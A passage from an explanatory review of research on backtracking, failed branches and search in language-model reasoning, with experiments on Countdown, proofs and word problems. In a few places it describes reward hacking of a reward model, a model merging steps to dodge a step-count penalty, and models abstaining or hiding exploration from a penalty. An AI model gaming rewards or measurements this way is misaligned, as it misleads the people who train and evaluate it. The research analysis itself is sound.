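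Another comparison used 12 difficult openings and allowed an exact final test. It compared VGB with having the language model write complete strings until one passed, which gives exactly the right proportions. VGB needed fewer steps on 10 of the 12 openings, but even at best it needed about two-fifths as many. The saving should be larger for longer answers, because a complete long string hardly ever passes by chance.

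VGB also found passing answers to the check-digit task faster than repeated straight-through writing did, once the value function had learned to recognise wrong check digits. VGB's advantage grew with the number of blocks. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the value function's errors can be arbitrarily large.

The results with a general-purpose language model are more modest. In one task, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, had to write a sentence without the letter "e", which it managed in 6 of 10,000 unaided attempts. A common method forbids every token that contains an "e". It produced a sentence about "two hamburgars", presumably because the model had already written "hamburg" and couldn't finish the word correctly without an "e". VGB can go back and choose another word, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, found its sentences coherent more often.

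When generating Python test cases, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than generation without backtracking, but showed no clear advantage in the types of object or the share of distinct answers. Backtracking helps only if the scores reflect earlier mistakes. VGB's accuracy advantage on this task disappeared when the value function received information only from the latest token instead of an average over the whole answer.

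### When the tester accepts wrong answers

The errors discussed in the previous sections mostly concern unfinished work. If the tester also accepts wrong finished answers, more searching makes it more likely that some answer will be accepted, but not that an accepted answer will be right.

Suppose a search draws independent candidates until the tester accepts one. Let *p* be the chance that a candidate is correct, *a* the chance that the tester accepts a correct candidate, and *f* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is

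$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}.$$

The number of candidates doesn't appear in the formula. Take a tester that accepts every correct answer and only 2% of wrong ones:

| Chance that a candidate is correct | Chance that the accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 1% | 34% |
| 0.1% | 5% |

The tester is equally good in each row, but on harder problems more wrong candidates come before each correct one, so the tester has more chances to accept a wrong one. In the middle row, the search stops after about 34 candidates on average, and it stops at a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

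A search that compares candidates and keeps the one with the highest score can even get worse as it considers more of them. With more candidates, it becomes more likely that one of them has a score that is much too high. In the bracket experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues varied the number of candidates for each token:

| Candidates per token | Valid answers | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|
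| 2 | 38.1% | 109 |
| 4 | 86.8% | 79 |
| 8 | 97.5% | 18 |
| 16 | 96.4% | 3 |
| 32 | 92.6% | 1 |

Going from 8 candidates to 32 quadrupled the computation and tripled the failures, probably because the search then almost always finds the tokens that the value function rates highest, including those it overrates. This result comes from one value function on one opening, and accuracy peaked later or not at all when the candidates were longer pieces of text. With eight-token pieces, accuracy rose from 76.2% with 16 candidates to 89.9% with 32.

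A better tester raises the highest accuracy the search can reach. If the tester in the earlier example accepted 0.2% of wrong answers instead of 2%, the accepted answer would be right 83% of the time instead of 34% on problems where 1% of candidates are correct.

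## Does training on failed branches make a model solve more problems?

Models trained on text that includes failed attempts have solved more puzzles, word problems and logic proofs than similar models trained only on clean solutions. In one arithmetic game, accuracy doubled. Part of the gain comes from the extra attempts a searching model gets at each problem. Most of the evidence comes from small, artificial tasks.

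### Search traces against clean solutions

The game is Countdown, a version of the Game of 24 in which the target varies. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used problems with four input numbers and a target between 10 and 100. A solution with no failed branches can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 in three lines: 74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, and 98 − 80 = 18. A search might start with 74 − 44, 44 − 36 and 44 − 24, and try several continuations of each before finding an answer.

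Gandhi and colleagues generated searches like this with 12 simple programs. Each program ran a depth-first or breadth-first search with one of two heuristics, which compared the sum of the remaining numbers with either the target or its factors. The programs searched 500,000 problems and solved 285,501 (57%). Gandhi and colleagues kept every search as text, including the failed ones. The text recorded the states, moves, backtracking and checks against the target. It left out the heuristic's estimates, so a model had to learn which states looked promising.

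Two language models, each with 250 million parameters, were then trained from scratch for the same number of steps. One learned from the 500,000 search traces. The other, the clean-data control, learned from a correct solution to each of the 500,000 problems, with no failed branches. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.27% and the control solved 25.73%, even though the control had trained on about 75% more solved problems. The gap was similar for targets absent from the training data.

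The searching model did slightly worse than the programs it learned from, but its task was harder because it had to do all the arithmetic itself. It made about two arithmetic errors per trace. On average, it shared 57% of its states with the program it most resembled and 27% with the one it least resembled, so it wasn't simply copying one program.

In a second stage, the model improved by training on its own searches. Using a method called STaR, Gandhi and colleagues had the model search training problems, then trained it on the successful traces. Three rounds added about five percentage points. A reinforcement learning method that rewarded correct and short traces added about six. The improved models also solved about 36% of a sample of 10,000 training problems that the programs had failed to solve when the dataset was made. Another of the 12 programs might have solved many of the same problems,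 so the 36% is less impressive than it sounds. On a separate set of 10,000 problems that none of the programs could solve, the models solved about 4%.

Formal logic gives a similar result. To prove that *p* implies "*p* or *q*", a prover can assume *p* and then choose which half of "*p* or *q*" to prove. Choosing *q* is legal but leads to a dead end, because *q* doesn't follow from the assumption. The prover has to go back and choose *p*.

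*Learn from Failure* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on about 110,000 theorems of this kind. One version learned from proofs that included the dead ends and instructions to backtrack. The control learned from proofs of the same theorems with the dead ends removed. In the test, the model proposed one move at a time, and Lean, a proof checker, worked out the resulting state. Of 1,000 theorems with longer proofs than any in training, the version trained on dead ends proved 88.7% and the control 59.3%.

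### Does a model trained on mistakes make more of them?

The failed branches in Countdown and in these proofs consist mostly of valid steps that don't reach the goal. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied faulty steps instead. They generated school-style word problems about quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of backpacks in a school with several film studios. A solution works out the quantities one by one, and the most common mistake is to start on a quantity before working out the ones it depends on.

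Ye and colleagues inserted this mistake into the training solutions and followed it immediately with a marker that cancelled it. The chance of a mistake before each step ranged from 1% to 50%. The control model trained on the same number of tokens, all from error-free solutions. Because mistakes use up tokens, the models trained on them saw fewer problems than the control.

The training problems needed at most 15 operations. Of the problems that needed 23, the control solved 78%, and a model trained with a 50% error rate solved 94%.

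Training on many mistakes mostly didn't make the model produce many of its own. With an error rate of 20%, the model cancelled a step fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on hard problems. The correct continuation still had an 80% chance of coming next in the training data, so a model that favours probable continuations will usually write it. With an error rate of 50%, the model cancelled two to four steps per problem. Masking the mistakes, so that the model read them in training but did not learn to write them, reduced that number. The finished solutions were still about as short as possible, with almost no unnecessary quantities.

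Genuine mistakes with corrections are hard to collect, so Ye and colleagues also tried fake ones. They took a quantity from later in the correct solution, named it too early, and cancelled it. Some of these "mistakes" were perfectly good steps, because the model could already have worked out that quantity. The table gives the accuracy on problems with 23 operations:

| Mistakes in the training data | Accuracy |
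|---|---|
| None | 78% |
| Genuine, 20% rate | 92% |
| Genuine, 50% rate | 94% |
| Fake, 20% rate | 91% |
| Fake, 50% rate | 61% |

A moderate number of fake mistakes helped almost as much as real ones, perhaps because they discouraged the model from skipping ahead. At the higher rate of fake mistakes, the training data contained many correct steps that were then cancelled, and the model did much worse than one trained without any mistakes.

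### How much comes from extra attempts?

A model that writes out a search gets many attempts at each problem, while a model trained on clean solutions normally gets one. In the *Stream of Search* comparison, the control wrote three moves and stopped, but the searching model could continue for up to 4,096 tokens. If all the problems were equally hard for the control and its attempts were independent, three attempts would raise its accuracy from 26% to 59%. The real increase would be smaller because some problems are much harder than others. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of model with equal computation, and the model trained on clean solutions did better on Countdown but worse on Sudoku.

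An and colleagues tested the same explanation by giving their control an outside program that ran a depth-first search. The program took ten possible moves from the model at each state and backtracked when they failed. With this program, the control proved 88.4% of the theorems, almost exactly as many as the model trained on dead ends. The control had therefore scored only 59.3% on its own mainly because it couldn't backtrack. Training on dead ends did make the search more efficient, since the model that did its own backtracking needed about 18,000 calls to Lean, compared with 31,101 for the control and its search program.

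Another Countdown experiment more clearly separates training from searching. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. Half of the training examples were correct solutions. The others contained the start of a correct solution, one bad step, and a "backtrack" marker. Two-fifths of the bad steps contained wrong arithmetic, and another two-fifths used a number that wasn't available. The rest were legal moves that differed from the reference solution, so a few may not have been bad. The control was trained only on correct solutions.

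At test time, the method they call self-backtracking samples several continuations. It takes some of those that contain the marker back by one step and tries again from there. At the end, it returns the candidate that the model considers most probable. The results for the smaller model, on targets that had appeared in training, were:

| Training data | Method at test time | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
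| Correct solutions only | Single most probable answer | 28.6% |
| Correct solutions only | Beam search, 16 candidates | 31.7% |
| Bad steps included | Single most probable answer | 28.9% |
| Bad steps included | 32 samples, no backtracking | 70.7% |
| Bad steps included | 32 samples, one round of backtracking | 73.5% |

Training on bad steps helped only when the model could search. When the model gave a single answer, the training made no real difference, except in the larger model, where accuracy fell from 34.0% to 27.6%.

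Extra samples were not enough by themselves either. When a separately trained reward model chose the best of eight answers, accuracy was 41.3%, and with 32 answers it fell to 25.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the search finds answers that the reward model overrates. With eight samples and no backtracking, the self-backtracking model reached 66.7%. It had learned to mark many of its own bad steps, which made it a better tester than the reward model.

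Extra computation is a poor explanation for the word-problem results. Ye and colleagues trained both models on the same amount of text, and the model trained with a 20% error rate rarely cancelled anything, so its solutions were barely longer than the control's. Yet it solved 92% of the hardest problems in the table, compared with 78% for the control.

### Learning to recover, or seeing more states?

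Two other explanations are that the model learns what to do after a failure, and that failed branches expose it to states that never occur in clean solutions. A Countdown solution passes through only a few states, but a search trace can include dozens. A model trained only on solutions has seen very few other states, so one wrong move puts it in a state unlike those it was trained on.

Ye and colleagues tested whether the error-free model could recover from its mistakes if it had help noticing them. The model's internal activations already contained much of the necessary information. A probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, could tell with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to be worked out. It also detected about 60% of the cases where the model had just named the wrong quantity. The researchers used the probe to delete suspect sentences and let the model try again,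 up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%.

A perfect detector would have helped much more, so the probe's missed errors account for some of the shortfall. But fine-tuning the error-free model on corrections with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, also brought little improvement. Training all of its weights on many corrections did work. Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one and takes much more training to learn.

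Their results don't rule out that the model trained on corrections makes fewer mistakes to begin with, since each cancelled step is also an example of a quantity that isn't ready yet. To separate this effect from the benefit of cancelling mistakes, one could stop the model from cancelling anything and measure how much its accuracy drops. The single-answer results of Yang and colleagues come close to this test, and in them exposure to bad steps did not improve the model's first attempt. However, Yang and colleagues masked the bad steps during training and used a different task.

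In the logic proofs, each explanation seems to account for part of the gain. An and colleagues trained another version that read the failed branches and learned when to backtrack, but masking kept it from learning to write those branches. It proved 75.6% of the theorems, 16 points more than the control and 13 points fewer than the version that also learned to write them.

They suggest that the best model tries some branches that may fail to get a fuller view of the problem. The model may also have learned from the failed branches which moves are sensible in states that the clean proofs never reach. A move that leads to a dead end in one proof may succeed in the next. In Ye and colleagues' word problems, by contrast, starting on a quantity too early is always wrong, and masking the mistakes had little effect on accuracy.

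Training on more failure did not always help. When An and colleagues chose training proofs regardless of length, instead of picking from the shortest, the traces contained longer failed searches, and the model's success rate fell from 88.7% to 72.4%.

### Putting the right step inside a failed search

Clean solutions are still useful to a model that searches. Moon, Park and Song (2024), in *Guided Stream of Search*, began with a Countdown model that had learned from search traces in the same way as the one in *Stream of Search*. When it failed on a training problem, they edited its trace:

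1. They found the last point at which the search was still on a known solution path.
2. They picked one of the moves that the model had tried from there and replaced it with the correct one.
3. They deleted everything after that move and let the model continue searching.
4. If it failed again, they repeated the process with the next correct move.

They then trained the model on the edited traces that reached a solution. In these traces, the search makes some wrong moves, finds the right one, and continues from it.

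The control in this experiment was another searching model, not one trained on clean solutions. It improved by reinforcement learning on its own searches, without the edited traces. After both models had gone through reinforcement learning, the model trained on edited traces solved 74.8% of problems with familiar targets and 73.3% of those with new ones, compared with 65.1% and 65.9% for the control. Giving the control an extra reward for each correct intermediate state it reached helped by less than one percentage point.

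The amount of failed search before the correct move also mattered. Traces contained little failure when Moon and colleagues replaced the first move the model had tried, and a lot when they replaced the last. Replacing a randomly chosen move worked best, by about two points. Traces with more failure looked more like text the model would have written itself, which makes them easier to learn from. But they left less of the 4,096-token limit for finding the solution, so fewer of them succeeded.

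### What reinforcement learning needs to start from

Reinforcement learning could not teach the chess network described earlier to find moves it hardly ever played. A similar limit could explain why some language models improve far more than others from the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes training two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. Both began with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%.

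The difference seemed to lie in four habits: backtracking, verification (checking intermediate results), setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama did before the training began. Qwen's improvement also coincided with a rise in backtracking and verification, while Llama showed little of either throughout.

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on a small set of examples before the reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, wrote examples that displayed the habits. With this preparation, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. In two control sets, the reasoning was either left empty or replaced with placeholder tokens of the same length. Llama stayed at about 30% to 35% with either set, so having room to write more was not enough. But the placeholders contained no attempts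 at the problem, so this control doesn't show what the model could achieve if it used the same number of tokens for independent attempts.

Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers prepared Llama for reinforcement learning just as well as examples with correct answers. This makes sense because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, so the examples don't have to supply them. They only have to get the model to try something, notice that it fails and try something else. The reward can then favour the searches that succeed. When the examples contained all four habits, training increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two.

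Gandhi and colleagues also ran a test closer to the clean-data controls in the earlier experiments. They sorted mathematical web pages by whether they showed the habits, then had a model rewrite each page as a question, a line of thought and an answer, keeping the habits where they were present and not adding them where they were absent. This gave two training sets in the same format, each with 8.3 million tokens. Under reinforcement learning, Llama improved about as much as Qwen if it had first trained on the set with the habits, but only a little if it had first trained on the set without them.

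These results seem to conflict with Ye and colleagues' finding that light fine-tuning can't teach a model to correct errors. But Ye and colleagues began with a model that had never seen a correction, while Llama's original training data probably contained some. Llama also went through reinforcement learning afterwards, which gave it much more practice.

### From puzzles to other problems

In Countdown, propositional logic and the generated word problems, a program can check every answer exactly, and the designers can produce as many failed attempts as they want. Many real tasks lack these features. An and colleagues didn't test their method on general mathematics, partly because existing proof libraries contain hardly any failed attempts. The models trained in these experiments were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

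The gains are unlikely to be the same size on other tasks. *Stream of Search* doubled accuracy on a game where almost every problem requires search, compared with a control that had only one attempt. On a task where the first approach usually works, the gain would be much smaller.

The shortage of failed attempts in ordinary text is probably a more general problem. Ye and colleagues point out that people who notice a mistake while writing an article usually delete it. Gandhi and colleagues examined 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent. In this respect, most of a language model's training text is closer to the clean-data controls than to the search traces.

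A model may not need to keep writing failed branches after it has learned from them. Yang and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter model on only the correct solutions it had found by searching. After one round, the accuracy of its single most probable answer had risen by about 40 points, nearly matching the accuracy it had achieved by searching. After three rounds, its single answers were more accurate than its searches.

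## Can a model reason well without failed branches in its text?

A model can solve many problems without writing a failed branch, and its attempts at a given problem tend to be right more often when a smaller share of their text is in abandoned branches. But the best results of this kind depend on failures elsewhere, either in other attempts that are discarded or in earlier searches that supplied the training data.

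The evidence is still a serious challenge to the thesis that failed branches are a necessary part of finding a solution. If a failed branch also makes the rest of the trace worse, exploring could hurt a model's reasoning more than it helps.

### The failed-step fraction

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, looked for features that separate correct traces from incorrect ones. They tested ten reasoning models on 300 competition mathematics problems and 198 difficult science questions. Each model answered every question 16 times, which let the researchers compare its correct and incorrect attempts at the same question. This comparison controls for difficulty, since harder questions lead to both longer traces and more wrong answers.

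To find the failed branches, Feng and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet redraw each trace as a graph with one node for each reasoning step. Claude coloured successful steps blue and failed attempts pink, without seeing the correct answer. The failed-step fraction is then

$$\text{FSF} = \frac{\text{number of failed steps}}{\text{number of all steps}}.$$

If a trace has 20 steps and 5 of them belong to abandoned attempts, its failed-step fraction is 25%.

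A step counts as failed if the model abandons the attempt it belongs to, even if the step itself is correct. The failed-step fraction therefore combines dead ends, surplus branches and branches with faulty steps. A trace can also have a failed-step fraction of zero and a wrong answer, if the model reaches that answer without abandoning any attempt.

Traces with a lower failed-step fraction were more often correct for all ten models, on both mathematics and science. Shorter traces and traces with less rechecking also tended to be better, but less consistently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, did better on mathematics when it rechecked more. How early the first failure occurred made little difference.

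Feng and colleagues then used the failed-step fraction to choose answers. They generated 64 traces for each problem in AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems, and kept the trace with the lowest fraction. They report a gain over a random choice of up to 10% in their introduction and roughly 5% to 13% in their detailed results. Choosing the shortest trace, or the one with the least rechecking, usually helped less.

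### Deleting a failed branch

The selection experiment doesn't show that failed branches cause wrong answers, because a low failed-step fraction may just be a sign that an attempt went well. Feng and colleagues therefore also edited traces. They took 80 incorrect traces by DeepSeek-R1 and 160 by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and cut each one off just after a failed branch. The model then continued from that point eight times. In other versions, they first deleted the failed branch or replaced it with a short summary. The table shows how often the continuations reached the right answer:

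| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 percentage points. Feng and colleagues conclude that current models are still partly influenced by their mistakes after backtracking.

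When a conventional search program backtracks, it restores the earlier state exactly, so nothing from the failed branch affects what it does next. In Tree of Thoughts, the outside program similarly gives the model only the numbers that remain on the current branch. But when a model searches within a single trace, the abandoned text stays in its context and can influence every later token. A wrong intermediate result or an unhelpful way of setting up the problem may turn up again in the next attempt.

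For DeepSeek-R1, replacing a failed branch with a summary worked almost as well as deleting it, so most of the harm came from the full text of the attempt rather than the information that it had failed. But for the first failed branch of gpt-oss-120b, a summary recovered only 1.5 of the 8.4 points.

One possible compromise is to let the model explore and then remove the exploration from its context. *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) describes training a model to put exploratory work and its conclusion in separately labelled blocks. A program can then delete the exploration and keep the conclusion. The model still writes failed branches, but it doesn't have to read them again at every later step.

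### Rumination and overlong reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 often keeps working after it has reached an answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's traces into a first pass, which reaches an interim answer, and later cycles that reconsider it. Some cycles try a new approach. Others go back over something the model has already checked, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination.

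One of their examples asks how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them, Pierre, Rosa and Thomas, must sit together. Treating the three as a single block gives the correct answer, 5! × 3! = 720. R1 found this answer first. It then fixed Pierre's seat, put the other two on either side of him, and got 240, which counts only the seatings with Pierre in the middle. It kept comparing methods and reached a third answer, 480, in the twentieth cycle.

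Marjanović and colleagues sampled 50 traces from R1 for each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024. On several problems, and across the dataset as a whole, accuracy rose with trace length, peaked and then fell. Multiplication of numbers with 7 to 11 digits showed a similar pattern. R1 always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed with more than twelve, whatever the trace length. On grade-school word problems, cutting the number of tokens by nearly half caused little loss of accuracy.

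They suggest two reasons why overlong traces do badly. The model may start on a wrong approach and keep trying until it gives up, or it may find the right answer, wrongly reject it and settle on another. The extra reasoning is a symptom of failure in the first case and the cause of it in the second. They also warn against treating their results as evidence that more reasoning doesn't help, since the model may need a long trace to solve a problem at all.

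In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) studied where backtracking occurs in a trace. In their tasks, a model must find the best explanation for some evidence, such as a diagnosis that fits a patient's symptoms. Incorrect attempts contained more backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and branching around the middle of the trace than correct ones did. They conclude that this activity accompanies wrong answers "rather than successful self-correction".

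However, incorrect traces contained more unresolved contradictions from the first steps, so the backtracking may have been a response to earlier problems. Salimi and colleagues also compared traces within each dataset, not within each question, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. They used a language model to label the steps and did not systematically test its accuracy.

The timing and grouping of backtracking may matter too. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that early, isolated backtracking often occurs in successful traces, while late, clustered backtracking tends to occur with wrong answers.

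### Why unsuccessful traces contain more failed branches

A search that stops when it succeeds will have more failed branches in its unsuccessful runs than in its successful ones, even if those branches do no harm. Suppose a model tries up to five approaches to a problem, and each has a 30% chance of working, regardless of what came before. The model solves the problem 83% of the time. Its successful runs contain 1.3 failed branches on average, and its unsuccessful runs always contain five.

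In this example, failed branches strongly predict wrong answers. But if the model had to stop after its first failed branch, its success rate would fall from 83% to 30%. Comparing attempts at the same question, as Feng and colleagues did, doesn't remove this problem, because all the traces could come from one question.

Deleting branches is a better test, but Feng and colleagues edited only traces that had ended in a wrong answer. Suppose that partway through a trace, a model has a 30% chance of reaching the right answer, and the text it writes next is equally likely to raise that chance to 50% or lower it to 10%. Traces in which the chance fell are more likely to end in failure, so they make up 64% of the incorrect traces. Among incorrect traces, the average chance of success after the new text is therefore 24%. Deleting the text from those traces would raise accuracy from 24% to 30%, even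 though such text does no harm on average.

The edits suggest that the deleted branches made success less likely in the traces where they occurred. Testing whether failed branches do harm in general would require editing correct traces too, including those where a failure led the model to a better idea. The edits also didn't test reasoning without failed branches, because the model could still explore and abandon new ones after each deletion.

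Editing successful traces can instead lower accuracy. *Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a model answered 98.95% of questions correctly when given full reasoning traces. Removing the reflections that the paper's method classified as redundant lowered accuracy to 93.70%, and truncating the traces to the same length lowered it to 73.60%. Because accuracy started at almost 99%, no edit could have raised it much, so this experiment is biased in the other direction, toward showing harm.

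Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, separated some of the failures that the failed-step fraction combines. They studied Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning tasks, where a program can work out whether a solution is still reachable. They then compared traces of similar length on the same task:

| What the trace contains | Odds of a wrong final answer, relative to similar traces |
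|---|---|
| A final answer that contradicts earlier results or the task | 10.1 times |
| A result that earlier results don't permit | 2.9 times |
| A branch abandoned while it could still succeed | 1.07 times |
| A result derived again after other work | 0.98 times |
| More searching or checking after a correct solution | 0.08 times |

Faulty steps were associated with wrong answers far more than abandoned branches were. Abandoning a good branch mainly added time, and a typical detour took up about a fifth of the trace. The last row suggests that Qwen3-8B seldom reached a correct solution and then switched to a wrong one on these tasks, although any trace that contains a correct solution is already more likely to end with one.

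These are also correlations, and the label for abandoned branches is less reliable than the others. Human reviewers confirmed 78% of the method's labels for unsupported deductions, but only 32% of its labels for branches abandoned too soon.

Backtracking and longer reasoning sometimes accompany success. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in their internal states instead of in text. When such a model switched from one answer to another, its accuracy was 34% higher than when it did not switch. In 72% of these switches, the model abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question in meaning. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) found that a Gemini 2.0 model averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded at hard programming tasks and 8.10 when it failed.

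### One long search or many short attempts

A model can avoid failed branches within a trace by using parallel search, in which it writes several independent traces and something else chooses between them. In sequential search, all the attempts are in one trace and each follows from the last.

Qin and colleagues compared backtracking models with direct models, using the same amount of compute for each. The backtracking models learned from the traces of a depth-first search program, and the direct models learned from only the successful path in each trace. At test time, a backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. A direct model wrote several short solutions, and Qin and colleagues counted the problem as solved if any of them was correct.

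Equal compute here means an equal number of arithmetic operations, not an equal number of tokens. A model processes each new token together with all the earlier ones in the trace, so long traces take more computation per token. By Qin and colleagues' formula, one trace of 4,096 tokens takes their smaller model about 40% more computation than eight traces of 512.

On Countdown, the direct model did better at every level of computation. Qin and colleagues identify two weaknesses in the backtracking model:

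- It copied the program's way of searching, including its inefficiencies. The program solved only 57% of the training puzzles, and making the backtracking model larger brought no improvement. The direct model improved with size and solved most of its puzzles within ten attempts.
- It wrote out steps that it could have done internally. When they trained another model on traces that skipped one intermediate step, it solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, compared with 102 for the original, and roughly matched the direct model.

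The backtracking model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the depth of the search. Their Countdown puzzles take three moves, while a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. If each choice had a 90% chance of being right, a direct attempt would succeed 73% of the time with three choices, but only about once in 194 attempts with 50. Starting over also discards every correct choice, whereas backtracking can keep most of them. Real Sudoku is less extreme because logic determines many of the cells.

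They tested this explanation by changing the depth of both games. When they joined two Countdown puzzles, the direct model's lead shrank and sometimes disappeared. When they filled in ten more Sudoku cells in advance, the backtracking model's lead shrank for the larger models, but the results for the smaller ones were unclear.

The direct model also relied on a perfect tester. When Qin and colleagues chose the most common answer instead of checking each one, sampling many times on Countdown was about as accurate as a single attempt. Countdown puzzles often have several correct solutions, which puts this kind of voting at a disadvantage.

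Voting has also done worse than sequential search in larger models. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared voting with traces that build on earlier attempts, on five open models and three benchmarks. With the same number of tokens, the sequential method did better in 95.6% of the configurations. This result would be surprising if earlier attempts mainly misled a model.

Repeated sampling can also help for a reason that has little to do with search. *Recursive Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that its baseline most often failed by giving no answer, which happened on about 35% of problems in two benchmarks. Much of the gain from extra samples came from getting answers to problems where the first trace had reached its length limit.

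### Choosing a clean trace or improving the first guess

Sampling 64 traces and keeping the one with the lowest failed-step fraction is itself generate-and-test. The test rejects the other 63, so the candidates that fail are whole traces rather than branches within a trace.

This method also works only if the model writes down its failed branches. If it never did, every trace would have a failed-step fraction of zero, and choosing by that fraction would be no better than choosing at random.

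Sampling until an answer passes also moves the failures out of the final text and into discarded attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, an average of 19 attempts fail before one succeeds, even if the successful one contains no failed branches. At 0.5%, the average is 199. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each new problem often takes exponentially more computation.

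A generator has improved if its first attempt is right more often, without selection among several attempts. One way to achieve this is distillation, which here means training a model to produce directly what a search has found. The strong chess networks that play without search were trained this way, as was Yang and colleagues' Countdown model, whose single answers eventually beat its searches.

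Qin and colleagues trained their direct model on solutions found by a search program, after removing the failed branches from the text. They then gave the model reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Afterwards, it solved 82 of the 200 test puzzles on its first attempt. It could already solve those 82 before reinforcement learning, but it sometimes needed up to 64 samples. It no longer needed the extra attempts because it had learned to put a good candidate first.

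*ChainPrune* (2026) reports a possible case of the same kind in larger models. Training on pruned reasoning chains reduced tokens by 28.1% on average, while accuracy stayed the same or improved on mathematics and programming benchmarks. This is evidence that models can reason well with less exploration, but most of the text remained, so it does not show that they can reason well with none.

Training can improve a model's first guess while making later guesses less useful. After reinforcement learning, the direct Countdown model produced less varied solutions, so further samples helped it much less than before. The backtracking model improved at every level of computation after the same kind of training. With its full 4,096 tokens, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, including some that the direct model got wrong on its first guess.

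## What does a model learn when every flawed step is penalised?

If the penalty for a failed attempt is large enough, a model gets more reward by skipping a hard problem than by trying to solve it. Most published experiments have used milder penalties, on wrong answers or on length, and accuracy has usually stayed about the same or improved.

Suppose that each try at a problem succeeds with probability *q*, regardless of earlier tries. Success earns 1, and each failed try costs *λ*. A model that keeps trying until it succeeds fails (1 − *q*)/*q* times on average, so the whole effort is worth

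$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

Giving up at the start is worth 0, so trying pays only if *λ* is less than *q*/(1 − *q*).

| Chance of success per try | Average number of failures | Trying pays if *λ* is below | Value of trying at *λ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.01 | −3.95 |

As the penalty rises, the model gives up on the hardest problems first. A player who makes random moves in the Game of 24 with 4, 9, 10 and 13 succeeds on average once in 432 tries, so a penalty of 0.0024 is enough to make the expected reward for trying negative.

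A real model doesn't know *q* exactly. Suppose half of the problems have *q* = 0.5, the other half have *q* = 0.01, and the model can't tell them apart. With *λ* = 0.05, its best policy is to try four times and then stop, because after four failures the problem is probably a hard one. It then solves 94% of the easy problems and 4% of the hard ones.

### Four ways to respond to a large penalty

Developers want the model to respond by raising *q*, and the penalty does encourage this. With *λ* = 0.05, raising *q* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the value of trying from 0.55 to 0.80. Without a penalty, trying until success is worth 1 whatever *q* is, so the reward doesn't favour a better first guess.

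The second response is to abstain. If a model abstains on a class of problems, it never succeeds at them and training has no successes to reinforce, so *q* may never rise unless practice on other problems carries over.

The model can also commit to its first guess without checking it. If a wrong final answer earns 0 and only abandoned attempts are penalised by *λ*, an unchecked guess earns *q* on average, which is more than searching earns when *λ* exceeds *q*. At *q* = 0.5 and *λ* = 0.6, the model earns the most by guessing every time, which gets half of the problems wrong, although it could solve them all by searching. Penalising a wrong final answer by *λ* as well removes this incentive.

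Finally, the model can try alternatives where the penalty doesn't apply. It might compare them in its activations without writing them down, or write them in a form that the penalty doesn't count. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) reports a simple case of miscounting, in which a model penalised for solutions with too many steps began merging several steps into one paragraph.

### Credit for a failed branch in a correct solution

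The earlier trace tries 4 + 9 = 13, backs out and then solves the puzzle. An outcome reward gives every token in the trace the same score, as Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. A single update therefore reinforces the dead end along with the solution.

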